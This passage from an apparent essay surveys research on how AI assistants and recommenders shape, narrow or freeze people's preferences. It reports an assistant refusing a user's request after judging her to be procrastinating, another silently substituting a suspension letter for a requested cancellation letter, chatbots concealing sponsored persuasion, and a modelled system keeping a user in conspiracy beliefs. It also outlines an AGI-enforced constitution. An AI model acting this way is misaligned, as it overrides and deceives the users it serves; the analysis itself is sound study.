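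OpenAI's promise matches the distinction between placement and persuasion in the book experiment. If the company keeps it, the ads in ChatGPT should work more like sponsored books at the top of a list, which had little effect on choices. However, users would struggle to tell if a company broke such a promise. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, it almost doubled the sales of sponsored books compared with search, yet few people identified what it was promoting.

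### Profiting from products that look better than they are

A platform can also mislead customers without saying anything false, by choosing which products they see. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, model a platform that offers a user one product at a time and sets its price. The model works as follows:

1. Each product is of high or low quality. The user gains from high quality and gets nothing from low quality, and in both cases she pays the price.
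2. Some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning that something hides their faults for a while. The researchers' examples include mobile games with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins.
3. A low-quality product without gloss produces bad news at a constant average rate as she uses it. A glossy one produces none until the gloss wears off, which happens at a random time. A high-quality product never produces any.
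4. The longer she uses a product without bad news, the more confident she becomes that it is good, and the more she will pay.
5. Before AI, neither side knows which products are glossy. With AI, the platform can tell from the behaviour of similar users, and the user doesn't realise that it can.

Suppose that out of 100 products, 50 are good, 25 are bad but not glossy, and 25 are bad and glossy. A platform that can spot the glossy ones could help the user by leaving them out, which would raise the share of good products from half to two-thirds. But it could also offer her the glossy ones.

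The platform's choice depends on how long gloss lasts. Suppose a bad product without gloss shows its faults after a month on average. If the platform offers a product without gloss, which may be good or bad, there is a 68 per cent chance that no faults have appeared after three months. For a glossy product, the chance is only 7 per cent if gloss lasts about a week on average, but 90 per cent if it lasts 20 months. The platform therefore keeps its customer by avoiding glossy products when gloss is short-lived, but can earn more from products it knows are bad when gloss lasts long. After three months without visible faults, the user would put the chance that her product is good at about two in three and pay a price based on that estimate, even though the product is worthless.

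Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that AI makes both the user and the platform better off when gloss wears off quickly enough. When gloss lasts long enough, the platform gains and the user loses, and a larger range of products increases her loss. In the example, a platform with two products has at least one glossy product 44 per cent of the time, and a platform with ten has at least one 94 per cent of the time.

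These results depend on the user not suspecting anything. If she treated every unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform might be unable to use its information. Real customers probably fall between these extremes, and the book experiment suggests that many are closer to the trusting one.

The user in this model always wants high quality. The platform changes only what she believes and how soon she finds out that she is wrong, so a provider can lead people into harmful choices without changing what they want. A chatbot could make a product seem better than it is by praising it and casting doubt on the alternatives. The harm would depend on the purchase. A reader can give up on a dull novel after 50 pages, but someone who buys a poor pension may not find out for decades.

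### Rival persuaders and better beliefs

If two parties in an election used equally persuasive chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues discuss such contests but did not test one, because each conversation in their study presented only one side. They add that the companies supplying the chatbots could still tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A shopper has less protection than a voter, because the chatbot that recommends the sponsored book also describes the competing books. She would have to seek a second opinion, and most people in the book experiment saw no reason to.

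Persuasion can also correct mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Costello and others in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The experiment followed participants for two months. It measured only beliefs, but beliefs can affect what people want. Someone who refused a vaccine because of a conspiracy theory might want it after learning that the theory was false. The AI would have changed her preference, and she would probably be glad of it.

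Costello and others have since found that language models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well. The result depends on what the model has been told to argue and on whether its claims are true. In the contest with human persuaders, some models were more accurate than the people and others far less. The listeners could hardly tell the difference, so those who had changed their minds for good reasons had little way of knowing that their reasons were good.

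## How convenience moves wants toward what is cheap to supply

Wants can also change without any persuasion, because one option takes less effort than another. People use what is easy, what they use shapes what they like, and what they like guides their next choice. Drift is the gradual movement of wants toward what the provider supplies most easily.

Suppose the jazz lover's assistant plays recordings in the evening only when she asks, and doesn't try to keep her listening. Going to the club still requires a train ride, a ticket and a late night, while for the recordings she only has to ask. When she is tired, she chooses the recordings. If a year of such evenings leaves her caring less about the club, her want has drifted, although neither she nor the company intended it.

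### How use builds a taste

Economists have a standard way of linking past use to present wants. In *Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988), a person's utility at any moment depends on two goods, *y* and *c*, and on a stock *S* that sums up her past consumption of *c*:

$$U(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]$$

In Becker and Murphy's model, how much a person enjoys *c* today depends on how much of it she consumed yesterday, but this is not true of *y*. They call this effect of past consumption "learning by doing". They had addictive goods in mind, but the same formula could describe a growing taste for jazz.

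Two of their results bear on convenience. At some levels of use, a small change can grow into a large rise in consumption or a rapid fall to zero. Addicts also respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones. If effort counts as part of the price, an assistant that permanently makes recordings easier to access should change habits more than a free weekend of streaming would.

In Becker and Murphy's model, consumers foresee how using something today will change what they want tomorrow, and they allow for it. The evidence for such foresight is mixed. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports that earlier findings of smokers responding to future prices are very fragile, but its own test, which uses cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet brought into force, finds that smoking falls once a tax rise is announced. In Allcott and colleagues' social media experiment, people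 prepared for a coming change much less than full foresight would imply. Drift can happen with or without foresight, because it requires past use to affect present wants, and foresight only gives people a chance to avoid it.

Some pleasures need more of this stock than others. The economist Tibor Scitovsky distinguished comfort from stimulation in his book *The Joyless Economy*, and argued in one of its chapters, *Our Disdain for Culture* (1992), that all enjoyment of stimulation is skilled consumption. Reason's *The Joyless Economy* (1977), a review of the first edition, explains his reasoning that novelty is most enjoyable when mixed with something familiar, and that people have to learn something before it can be familiar. A listener who knows the tune can follow what a saxophonist does to it, while one who doesn't may hear only a lot of fast notes. Enjoying a comfort such as a warm bath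 takes no such learning.

Becchetti and Lubicz, in *Scitovsky Was Right…and There Is More*, describe comfort goods as relieving pain or stress and giving temporary pleasure, at the risk of dependence. They argue that these goods thereby hinder people from developing the skills that stimulating goods require. If so, a provider that makes comfort easier to get attracts people now and leaves them less able to enjoy stimulating goods later.

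People may prefer comfort to stimulation. A commentator quoted in Wilson Quarterly's *What Do Consumers Really Want?* replies that people neglect stimulation without having examined the alternatives and decided against it. That seems right, but they might still choose comfort if they did examine them. Reason's reviewer says the data show Americans consuming too much comfort and too little pleasure, but consumption figures alone can't establish how much is too much. Scitovsky's readers also disagree about the remedy. The economist Juliet Schor credits him with exposing the gap between consumption and satisfaction but doubts that better-educated consumers would close it.

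### A small model of drift

The following model is my own illustration, and it is not evidence about how anyone behaves. A woman divides her time between a demanding good and an easier rival. Her taste for the demanding good, *a*, is the share of her time she would give it if both took equal effort. The rival is *k* times as easy. The share she actually gives the demanding good is *s*, and after each round her taste moves a fifth of the way toward what she did:

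$$s = \frac{a}{a + k(1-a)}, \qquad a_{\text{next}} = a + 0.2(s - a)$$

Suppose the rival is twice as easy (*k* = 2) and she starts with no preference (*a* = 0.5). Then *s* is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 0.33, and her taste for the demanding good falls to 0.47. In the next round she uses it a little less, and her taste for it falls again.

| Rounds completed | Taste (*a*) | Share of use (*s*) | Gap (*a* − *s*) |
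|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

(Each figure is rounded separately.) Her taste keeps falling toward zero. The gap between what she wants and what she does also shrinks, so a company that surveyed her regularly would see her dissatisfaction fall. But the gap between the taste she started with and what she does has grown from 0.17 to 0.46.

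If she starts with a taste of 0.8, her dissatisfaction rises until her taste has dropped to about 0.59, and then falls. A company might therefore hear complaints early on and mistake their later decline for success. The size of the rival's advantage affects only how fast her taste falls. If the rival is only 10 per cent easier, her taste takes nearly 60 rounds to fall from 0.5 to 0.25, instead of nine, but it still approaches zero.

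Adding a pull of 0.1(0.5 − *a*) per round toward her original taste, like the return to a baseline that Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume for users of recommenders, stops the drift near *a* = 0.27. At that point she gives the demanding good about 16 per cent of her time. With a pull one-fifth as strong, the drift stops near *a* = 0.09.

The model assumes that use forms taste, so it isn't evidence for that claim. It also leaves out boredom, which might lead someone who tires of the easy good to return to the harder one. Someone who rarely gets to the club might also value it more because the visits are rare. But if use does form taste and nothing counteracts this, a difference in effort is enough to make her preferences drift, even if nobody persuades her and no reward function favours the change.

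### What producers find worth making

The model holds *k* fixed, but in practice *k* depends on what the provider and its suppliers do. A company can raise it without taking anything away. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how Google redesigned the rules for extensions to its Chrome browser. Google did not ban any ad blocker, but the new rules limited what blockers could do. Developers dispute how much practical difference this made, but a user who wants the older, more flexible kind of blocking now has to switch browsers. Her want may be the same as before, but satisfying it takes more effort.

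Producers also respond to what the recommender rewards. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, cite reports that musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment rules. They model a platform on which each producer makes one item, and each user sees the item that best fits her tastes. A producer earns more by reaching more users, but higher-quality items cost more to make, and an exponent, β, sets how steeply that cost rises with quality.

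Suppose one listener likes only jazz and another likes only pop. A producer could make a crossover song that gives each of them some value *v*. If overall quality is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two attributes, the crossover's quality is √2 × *v*, and it costs 2^(β/2) × *v*^β. A pure jazz song and a pure pop song that give the same value cost 2 × *v*^β together. The crossover is therefore cheaper than the two separate songs when β is below 2 and more expensive when β is above 2. This comparison isn't a proof, but Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in this case, a market in which every producer makes the same genre is stable exactly when β is at most 2. Above that, producers spread out over many genres.

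In a market of crossover songs, the jazz lover hears crossover, and if use forms taste, she may come to prefer it. The model doesn't include this change in preference, because it holds everyone's tastes fixed. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (2024) treats research on producers who adapt and research on users whose preferences shift as separate lines of work. The two effects could reinforce each other, since if fewer people wanted a demanding good, fewer producers would make it, and *k* would rise for anyone who still wanted it. In my illustration, once her taste for jazz is low, it shrinks by about 10 per cent a round when *k* is 2 and by about 13 per cent when *k* is 3.

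Producers can also win recommendations with tricks that users dislike, such as misleading headlines. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can raise engagement through quality or, with less effort, through tricks. A user leaves if an item is worse than whatever else she could be doing. Suppose that the platform ranks items by engagement, tricks take no effort, and all users tolerate them equally. Creators can then win more recommendations by adding tricks until users are about to leave, so users end up hardly better off than if they had left. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would have no reason to use tricks, and users would keep any enjoyment they get from a plain item. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations.

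Items with more tricks also tend to have higher quality, both in the model and in data from Twitter. A creator who adds tricks has to add quality as well, or users will leave. Making tricks harder to use can therefore lower the average quality of what people consume, so a platform that cracks down on clickbait might end up with blander content.

### Tastes that people never discover

A recommender designed only to maximise its users' welfare can still favour what is popular. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a recommender that serves a majority and a minority with different tastes and has only a noisy signal of which group each user belongs to. Suppose 10 per cent of listeners like demanding music and the rest like popular music. If the signal is uninformative, popular music is the best guess for every listener, so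 the recommender never recommends anything else.

Demanding music gets more recommendations when the signal is more accurate. If the signal's typical error (its standard deviation) is half the distance between the two groups, Haupt's model implies that about 6 per cent of recommendations go to demanding music. If the error equals the full distance, the figure is below 1 per cent. Haupt proves that, as long as the errors are symmetric between the groups, the minority's content never gets a larger share of recommendations than the minority's share of the audience. With asymmetric errors, it can get up to twice that share. For instance, the signal might single out 20 listeners in every 100, ten of them from the minority, and the recommender might give all 20 the demanding music.

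What people get to try also affects what they believe they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. She uses past experience to estimate how much she likes each good. She revises her estimates when an experience turns out better or worse than she expected, and on average learns nothing when it doesn't surprise her.

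One of their examples has two goods, which could be jazz and pop. A piece of either would give her 1.0 units of enjoyment, but she expects 0.9 from jazz and 1.2 from pop. If her provider plays two jazz pieces and one pop song together, she expects 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 3.0 and gets 3.0. Her two mistakes cancel, so she has no reason to correct either. If she heard jazz alone, she would enjoy it more than she expected and revise her estimate upward.

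Della Lena and colleagues prove that a consumer learns her true tastes in the long run only if her experiences keep varying in every direction. If the provider eventually stops offering a good, she never finds out how much she likes it. She learns fastest overall by trying goods one at a time and equally often. Even then, the experience she needs to reach a given level of certainty grows with the square of the number of goods, so twice as many goods require four times as much experience. Nobody can sample a streaming catalogue that thoroughly, so the provider has a great deal of influence over which tastes she discovers.

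In a model by Della Lena and colleagues, a provider that knows nothing about a consumer's tastes slows her learning most by repeating the combinations she has already had most often. They compare this to Netflix's "Top 10" lists. Spotify's "Discover Weekly" playlists are closer to the opposite policy, which speeds up learning by offering what her past experience has covered least. A monopolist profits from letting her discover a good she underrates if that good would earn it more than her overrated favourite does. Otherwise it profits from keeping her mistaken, which comes close to lock-in.

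In this model, the consumer's underlying tastes never change, so her estimates of them are either right or wrong. In Scitovsky's account, practice creates part of the enjoyment, so there may be no fact about how much an untrained listener would like jazz. The practical result is similar, because the consumer's estimates determine her choices either way. Della Lena and colleagues add that such effects can occur without a provider understanding or intending them.

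### Evidence that choices and output are narrowing

AI assistance can make people's work more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some people wrote very short stories on their own, while others could first ask a language model for ideas. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

People's output can become more similar without their wants changing. A writer who accepts the same suggestion as everyone else may still like the stories she liked before, and accept it because she has only ten minutes and it is good enough. In terms of the illustration, *k* has risen and *s* has fallen, but we can't infer anything about *a* from either change.

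Studies of recommenders have the same limit, and they also have to account for how individual and collective variety can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten people each listen to a different artist, and a recommender gets them all to spend half their time on an eleventh. Each person hears two artists instead of one, but the eleventh artist gets half of all listening.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern by simulating two years of shopping and music listening, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners. At each choice, a simulated person took a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for herself. The researchers tried eight kinds of recommender and retrained each one every month. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items get equal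 use and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of it.

In the Last.fm simulations, the more people relied on recommendations, the more evenly each of them spread their listening, while the concentration of listening across all users changed little. In the Amazon simulations, the variety of each person's purchases changed only mildly, but purchases as a whole generally became more concentrated. With one recommender, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. In one example with that recommender, raising the share of choices taken from recommendations from 20 to 80 per cent increased coffee sales by 36 per cent and reduced sales of electrical outlets by 86 per cent.

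Barlacchi and colleagues then followed the simulated people over time and found that individual variety fell at every level of reliance, even when nobody took any recommendations. They conclude that the feedback between users and recommenders gradually narrows what each person consumes, but recommendations can't be the whole explanation. When simulated people choose for themselves, 80 per cent of the items they consider are either popular or ones they have chosen before, and this rule may produce much of the narrowing.

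Experiments with real users have produced conflicting results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar, including a randomised field experiment, in which recommendations led individuals to explore more widely but concentrated demand overall. They also cite a field experiment on Spotify, by David Holtz and others, as evidence that recommendations made individual listening less varied. The results seem to depend on the product, the recommender and how variety is measured.

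To detect drift, researchers would need to separate taste from ease. In the illustration, use equals taste when *k* is 1. An experiment could therefore give one group an easy option for several months, then make the easy and demanding options equally easy for everyone and test whether that group chooses the demanding one less often than a control group. Allcott and colleagues came close to this by paying people to use social media less. The participants' demand for it fell afterward, which supports the claim that use affects wanting but doesn't show that people lose a taste for anything more demanding.

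### Cheap supply for rare and demanding tastes

Cheap production can also widen the range of things people want. Suppose 300 people would each pay $5 for a documentary about a forgotten drummer. That $1,500 wouldn't cover a $20,000 production, but somebody might make the film if AI tools cut the cost to $1,000. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention that personalised recommendations have already encouraged low-budget films for specific audiences. In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, niche items got more purchases and listens when a simple recommender suggested items similar to a person's past choices.

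Lower costs don't guarantee variety, however. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, if all costs fell by the same proportion, producers would make better items in the same mix of genres, because the mix depends on how steeply costs rise with quality. The documentary gets made because its total cost has fallen below what its small audience will pay. The model doesn't include this threshold, since it assumes a fixed number of producers already in the market.

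AI can also make demanding things easier to try. If an assistant made the demanding good twice as easy as its rival, *k* would be 0.5, and the same equations would raise the woman's taste from 0.5 to 0.53, 0.57 and 0.60. An assistant that is told which tunes she knows could find a recording that plays one of them in a new way, the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar that Scitovsky recommends. In Della Lena and colleagues' model, pairing a new good with an established one can also speed up discovery if she already judges the established one correctly, because she can then attribute any surprise to the new one. They give the example of Microsoft Office, which many people bought for Word and which led them to discover Excel and PowerPoint.

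Whether such help builds a taste depends on which effort it removes. A reader stuck on a difficult novel can ask a chatbot to explain a passage, then read on with a little more skill. She can also ask for a summary of the remaining chapters, which tells her how the story ends but gives her no practice in reading difficult novels. Both requests take one sentence, and if both answers satisfy her, a log that records only satisfaction would show no difference between them.

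## How assistants that serve fixed preferences could freeze them

If providers can change what people want, one safeguard is to record what a person wants before the AI system has influenced her, and to score the system against that record. The system then can't gain by making her easier to please, because her later opinions don't count. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and those later opinions wouldn't count either. The danger is lock-in, where the system keeps people's wants as they are and resists later changes of mind.

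### Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist

Carroll and colleagues call the objective behind this safeguard the initial reward:

$$U_{IR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This objective differs from the real-time reward in only one subscript. It scores every step with the person's reward function at the first step, marked θ₀, even if her views have changed since.

As before, natural Bob would rather be left alone, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores conspiracy content at 100 and being left alone at −100. If he is his natural self when the system records his preferences, the best policy is to leave him alone for good, and the safeguard works. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him the content at every step, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

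Suppose that Bob changes his mind by chance with six steps left. Scored by the old record, showing him the content is still worth 600 points, and respecting his change of mind is worth −600. The system therefore shows him the content, and at the next step he is a conspiracy theorist again. Under initial reward, changing him back increases the total even at the last step, because his objection isn't counted, whereas under real-time reward it does so only if at least three steps remain.

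In this example, the system shows the content because the old Bob liked it, and keeping him a conspiracy theorist is a side effect. The system would have a direct incentive to keep him that way if he could interfere with it. For instance, if natural Bob closed the app, the system would lose 100 points a step, so a policy that prevented his doubts would score higher.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers could arrive at this objective through a common two-stage method, first learning a model of what someone wants and then training the AI against that fixed model. They imagine a therapy chatbot built this way for a man called Charlie, who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns, even if Charlie would inevitably question them later.

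Serving a person's old preferences doesn't always preserve them. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even though he is unhappy. The person's initial preferences fix the system's target, but whether those preferences stay the same depends on what the system does to reach it.

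A company could survey Bob periodically and retrain the system on his answers. Carroll and colleagues point out that this may not be enough, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants conspiracy content. Suppose Bob has a one in 50 chance of having doubts on any given day, the system dispels them by the next day, and the company surveys him monthly. The company would catch him in doubt about once every four years, and his answers to all the other surveys would suggest that the system was serving him well.

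Preferences might also freeze without anything pulling them back. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system which satisfies current preferences too perfectly may remove the friction that prompts people to revise them. For example, a jazz lover whose assistant finds her a good concert every week never has the dull month that might have led her to try opera. The opposite is also plausible, because someone who no longer has to search for concerts has more time to try other things.

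### Profiles that outlast what people want

Assistants with long-term memory already store preferences that their users no longer hold. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether they can detect when a stored preference is out of date. It gives a model six months of conversations with each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences change after life events. The users don't restate their preferences after these changes, so their latest explicit statements may be out of date. The model then answers five-option questions in which a user's old preference can appear as a tempting wrong answer.

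*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports that models revive lapsed interests, such as a cruise the user was once planning. In 77 per cent of the 1,554 preference histories it examines, the user kept returning to the same category. An assistant that assumed interests last would therefore usually be right, but it would fail users whose interests had changed.

An outdated profile is merely a nuisance if the user can easily overrule it. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, searched public posts for cases in which an assistant gave its profile of a user priority over the user's current request. In one case, a user asked for another image prompt as a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, said the user was procrastinating, and refused. Posts like this can't show how common the behaviour is, because people rarely write about an assistant that did as they asked.

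Yang also ran an experiment with 360 participants. When the assistant supplied a suspension letter instead of the requested cancellation letter, 75 per cent sent it, including 11 people who still said their final intention was to cancel. When the assistant objected openly, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched the instruction. The substitution is harder to detect than an open objection, because a log would show a completed task.

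An assistant that acts on its own may not show her a letter. If it has a standing instruction to book jazz, it keeps filling her evenings with jazz. If people come to like what they repeatedly experience, those bookings also renew a liking that had begun to fade.

### When models learn from people who learn from models

The same loop can occur across a whole population. Developers train language models on what people write and rate, people pick up ideas from the models, and developers train the next models on what people then write and rate. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop entrenches what people already believe, until alternatives disappear and contrary evidence hardly changes anyone's mind.

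In their model, an AI and its users all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps taking her own noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's current estimates, giving more weight to confident ones and discounting them all by a trust factor, λ₁. Each user then combines the AI's estimate, discounted by λ₂, with her own measurements. She treats the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes hers. She therefore counts her own evidence twice and passes the inflated confidence back to the AI.

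Each round trip multiplies confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, where *N* counts the users and the AI, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the trust factors. With 100 users and trust factors of 0.2, the multiplier is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 4. After five round trips, the original confidence has grown about a thousandfold without any new evidence. Because new measurements arrive at a steady rate, they soon carry almost no weight. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if the multiplier is 1 or less and is certain to settle on a false value if it is more than 1. With 100 users, trust factors just above 0.1 are enough to push the multiplier above 1.

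"False" here means only that the value isn't exactly right. If 100 users start with independent errors, the errors largely cancel, and the group could become permanently certain of something close to the truth. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to lower their trust as a group grows, so a large population doesn't guarantee a large multiplier. The model also concerns a question with a right answer, so it applies to wants only if people treat the AI's account of what others value as evidence of what is worth wanting.

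The researchers next simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy started with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum and revised it after consulting an "authority", another copy that drew its views from the group. On all four topics, opinions ended clustered near one extreme. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 200 rounds. A group that only averaged its opinions would have stayed near the middle, so the model's own leanings probably account for some of the movement.

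Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured their diversity by how far apart two random concepts tended to be in the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

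Other measures of diversity mostly gave similar results for the switches. The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check that a change in who was using the site didn't explain the results. In this group, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but the loss was statistically significant on only two.

These drops are weak evidence for lock-in. A new version differs from the old one in more than the age of its training data, and any of those differences could change what people ask about. The topics people ask about may not match what they believe, let alone what they want. A narrower range of topics over one year is also far from a state that nobody can leave. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

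### Falling behind a changing world

The truth in that model stays put. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, ask what happens when the values that suit people's circumstances keep moving. Their model follows a person's values *V*, her assistant's record of them *M*, and the values that would serve her best in her environment, *E*:

$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

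The dots stand for rates of change. The assistant pulls her toward its record with strength α, experience pulls her toward *E* with strength *w*, and the record catches up with her at rate λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but they grant that it could equally count as a kind of influence. If *E* moves at a constant speed, she ends up following it at a fixed distance of (α + λ)/(λ*w*) steps. With their default value of *w*, 0.05, the formula gives these lags:

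| Assistant's pull (α) | Record's learning rate (λ) | Steps she is behind the environment | Steps the record is behind her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 2.5 |

An assistant with the default settings doubles her lag, and a stronger pull lengthens it further unless the record is also updated faster. The last column helps to explain what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. People in the model use an assistant less when its record stops fitting them, but the size of that misfit doesn't depend on the assistant's pull. She therefore can't tell from the misfit how far she and the assistant have fallen behind together, and a sycophantic assistant could hide the misfit as well.

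These people's values lag behind the environment but change as fast as it does, and Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effects of a single shock always fade eventually. Change slows down only in an extension of the model, where institutions partly follow what people currently value. If institutions respond to people as strongly as people respond to their environment, society moves at a fraction of the pace that outside forces would set: half when assistants have no influence, a third with the default assistant, and a sixth when the assistant's pull is 0.4 and its record still updates slowly. The researchers call this double stagnation.

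In another extension, the assistant's record is partly a set of values fixed by its developer. In a stable environment, a purely personal record eventually matches the user's values and stops pulling on them, but the developer's values never change. Suppose two groups live in circumstances that call for values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If the developer's pull is as strong as the pull of experience, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

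Tomašev and colleagues suggest an assistant that weakens its influence on a user whose values have fallen behind the times. But someone would have to estimate how far behind she is, and so decide which values suit the times. The model contains no data on real people, so it can't show how strong an assistant's influence is in practice.

### Institutions that could last indefinitely

Old values have usually lost their hold when the people who held them died. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, could remove this limit. He imagines a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It could do so in four steps:

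1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim at enforcing it.
2. Give that AGI control over the police and the army, or build their robots to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident destroys it.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goal.

People living under such a constitution might not resent it. MacAskill expects that a future dictatorship could design its citizens, many of them digital, to endorse their leader, and would then have no reason to watch them. Anyone who judged that society by how many preferences it satisfied would find nothing wrong. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator if parents chose their children's values, or if people used new technology to make their own convictions unshakeable.

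A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. A government confident of 10 years in power could use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He isn't confident that any of it will happen, and the argument depends on AGI arriving, adopting the goal its makers intend, and keeping that goal for centuries. He also counts a society as locked in if its rulers could change their minds but never do.

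The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such a regime would last forever. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's earlier work, he observes that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, though that wouldn't help people living under it before then. He also objects to MacAskill's proposal for a central power that could stop change for a while to keep aggressive cultures from crowding out the rest. If short-term control can grow into permanent control, a temporary halt could also start lock-in.

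### When people have reason to want stability

AI could instead make values change faster by exposing people to arguments and experiences they would not have found alone. In Costello and others' experiment on conspiracy theories, which Tomašev and colleagues cite, belief in the theories fell by 20 per cent on average. The rising diversity among GPT-3.5 users also fits this view. Qiu and colleagues suggest diversity may have risen because people were learning to use more of what the models could do. But rapid change now doesn't rule out lock-in later. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, some agents switched sides before the whole group settled at one end.

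People may also want their preferences to stay stable. A woman who has loved jazz for 40 years, and hopes to go on loving it, is not locked in just because her assistant keeps booking jazz. And some commitments are useful only if they survive a change of mood. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her first instruction was pointless if the assistant always gives in, but she can no longer change her mind if it never does.

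Yang's definition of lock-in excludes cases in which the user has authorised the assistant to hold her to a rule. That separates Alice from the user whose assistant diagnosed procrastination, but it doesn't cover what the assistant should do when Alice withdraws the authorisation. A delay might help, because she could still change her mind but not on impulse. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' social media experiment took effect the next day, and Alice's assistant could likewise ask her to repeat her request in the morning.

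Societies face the same choice with higher stakes. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every change in the environment as one that people should follow, and that an anchor to older values could protect people when norms turn against human rights. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill notes that a democrat may think it reckless not to lock in her values when fascists could take power later. A fascist could reason the same way about democrats. MacAskill includes explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep a society's options open.

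### Telling freezing from ordinary stability

An assistant freezes a person's preferences when they would have changed without it but stay the same with it. Comparing her with her earlier self can't reveal this effect. Suppose that a woman's taste in music is at 2 in January, on a scale from 0 (only jazz) to 10 (only classical). Without her assistant it would have reached 6 by December, but with the assistant it is still 2. The assistant has made a difference of four points, even though her taste hasn't changed since January. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also compares preferences with what they would otherwise have been, and proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may move them away from a baseline path.

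Nobody can observe how one person's preferences would have changed without an assistant's memory, but researchers could estimate this for a group. They could switch off long-term memory for a random half of an assistant's users and follow both groups through events that often change what people want, such as a first child or a move to another city. If the assistant's memory freezes preferences, those of the users who still have it should change less. If both groups change equally little, memory isn't what is keeping their preferences the same.

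Bob's case suggests that researchers could record how often people who say they no longer like something return to it, and whether they return more often when the assistant remembers the old preference. Researchers could also give some long-standing users a blank profile. If those users' preferences then began to change while other users' stayed the same, the old profiles were probably holding them in place. If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because habit can preserve a preference after the system that froze it is gone.

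Qiu and colleagues call for randomised experiments to study the loop between models and populations. AI companies could run these on their own users. A company could withhold a new version from a random half of its users, to separate the version's effect from everything else that changed that month. To isolate the loop itself, the company would need to compare two versions that differed only in whether their training data included people's recent conversations with the AI.

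## Whether satisfying shaped preferences still measures welfare

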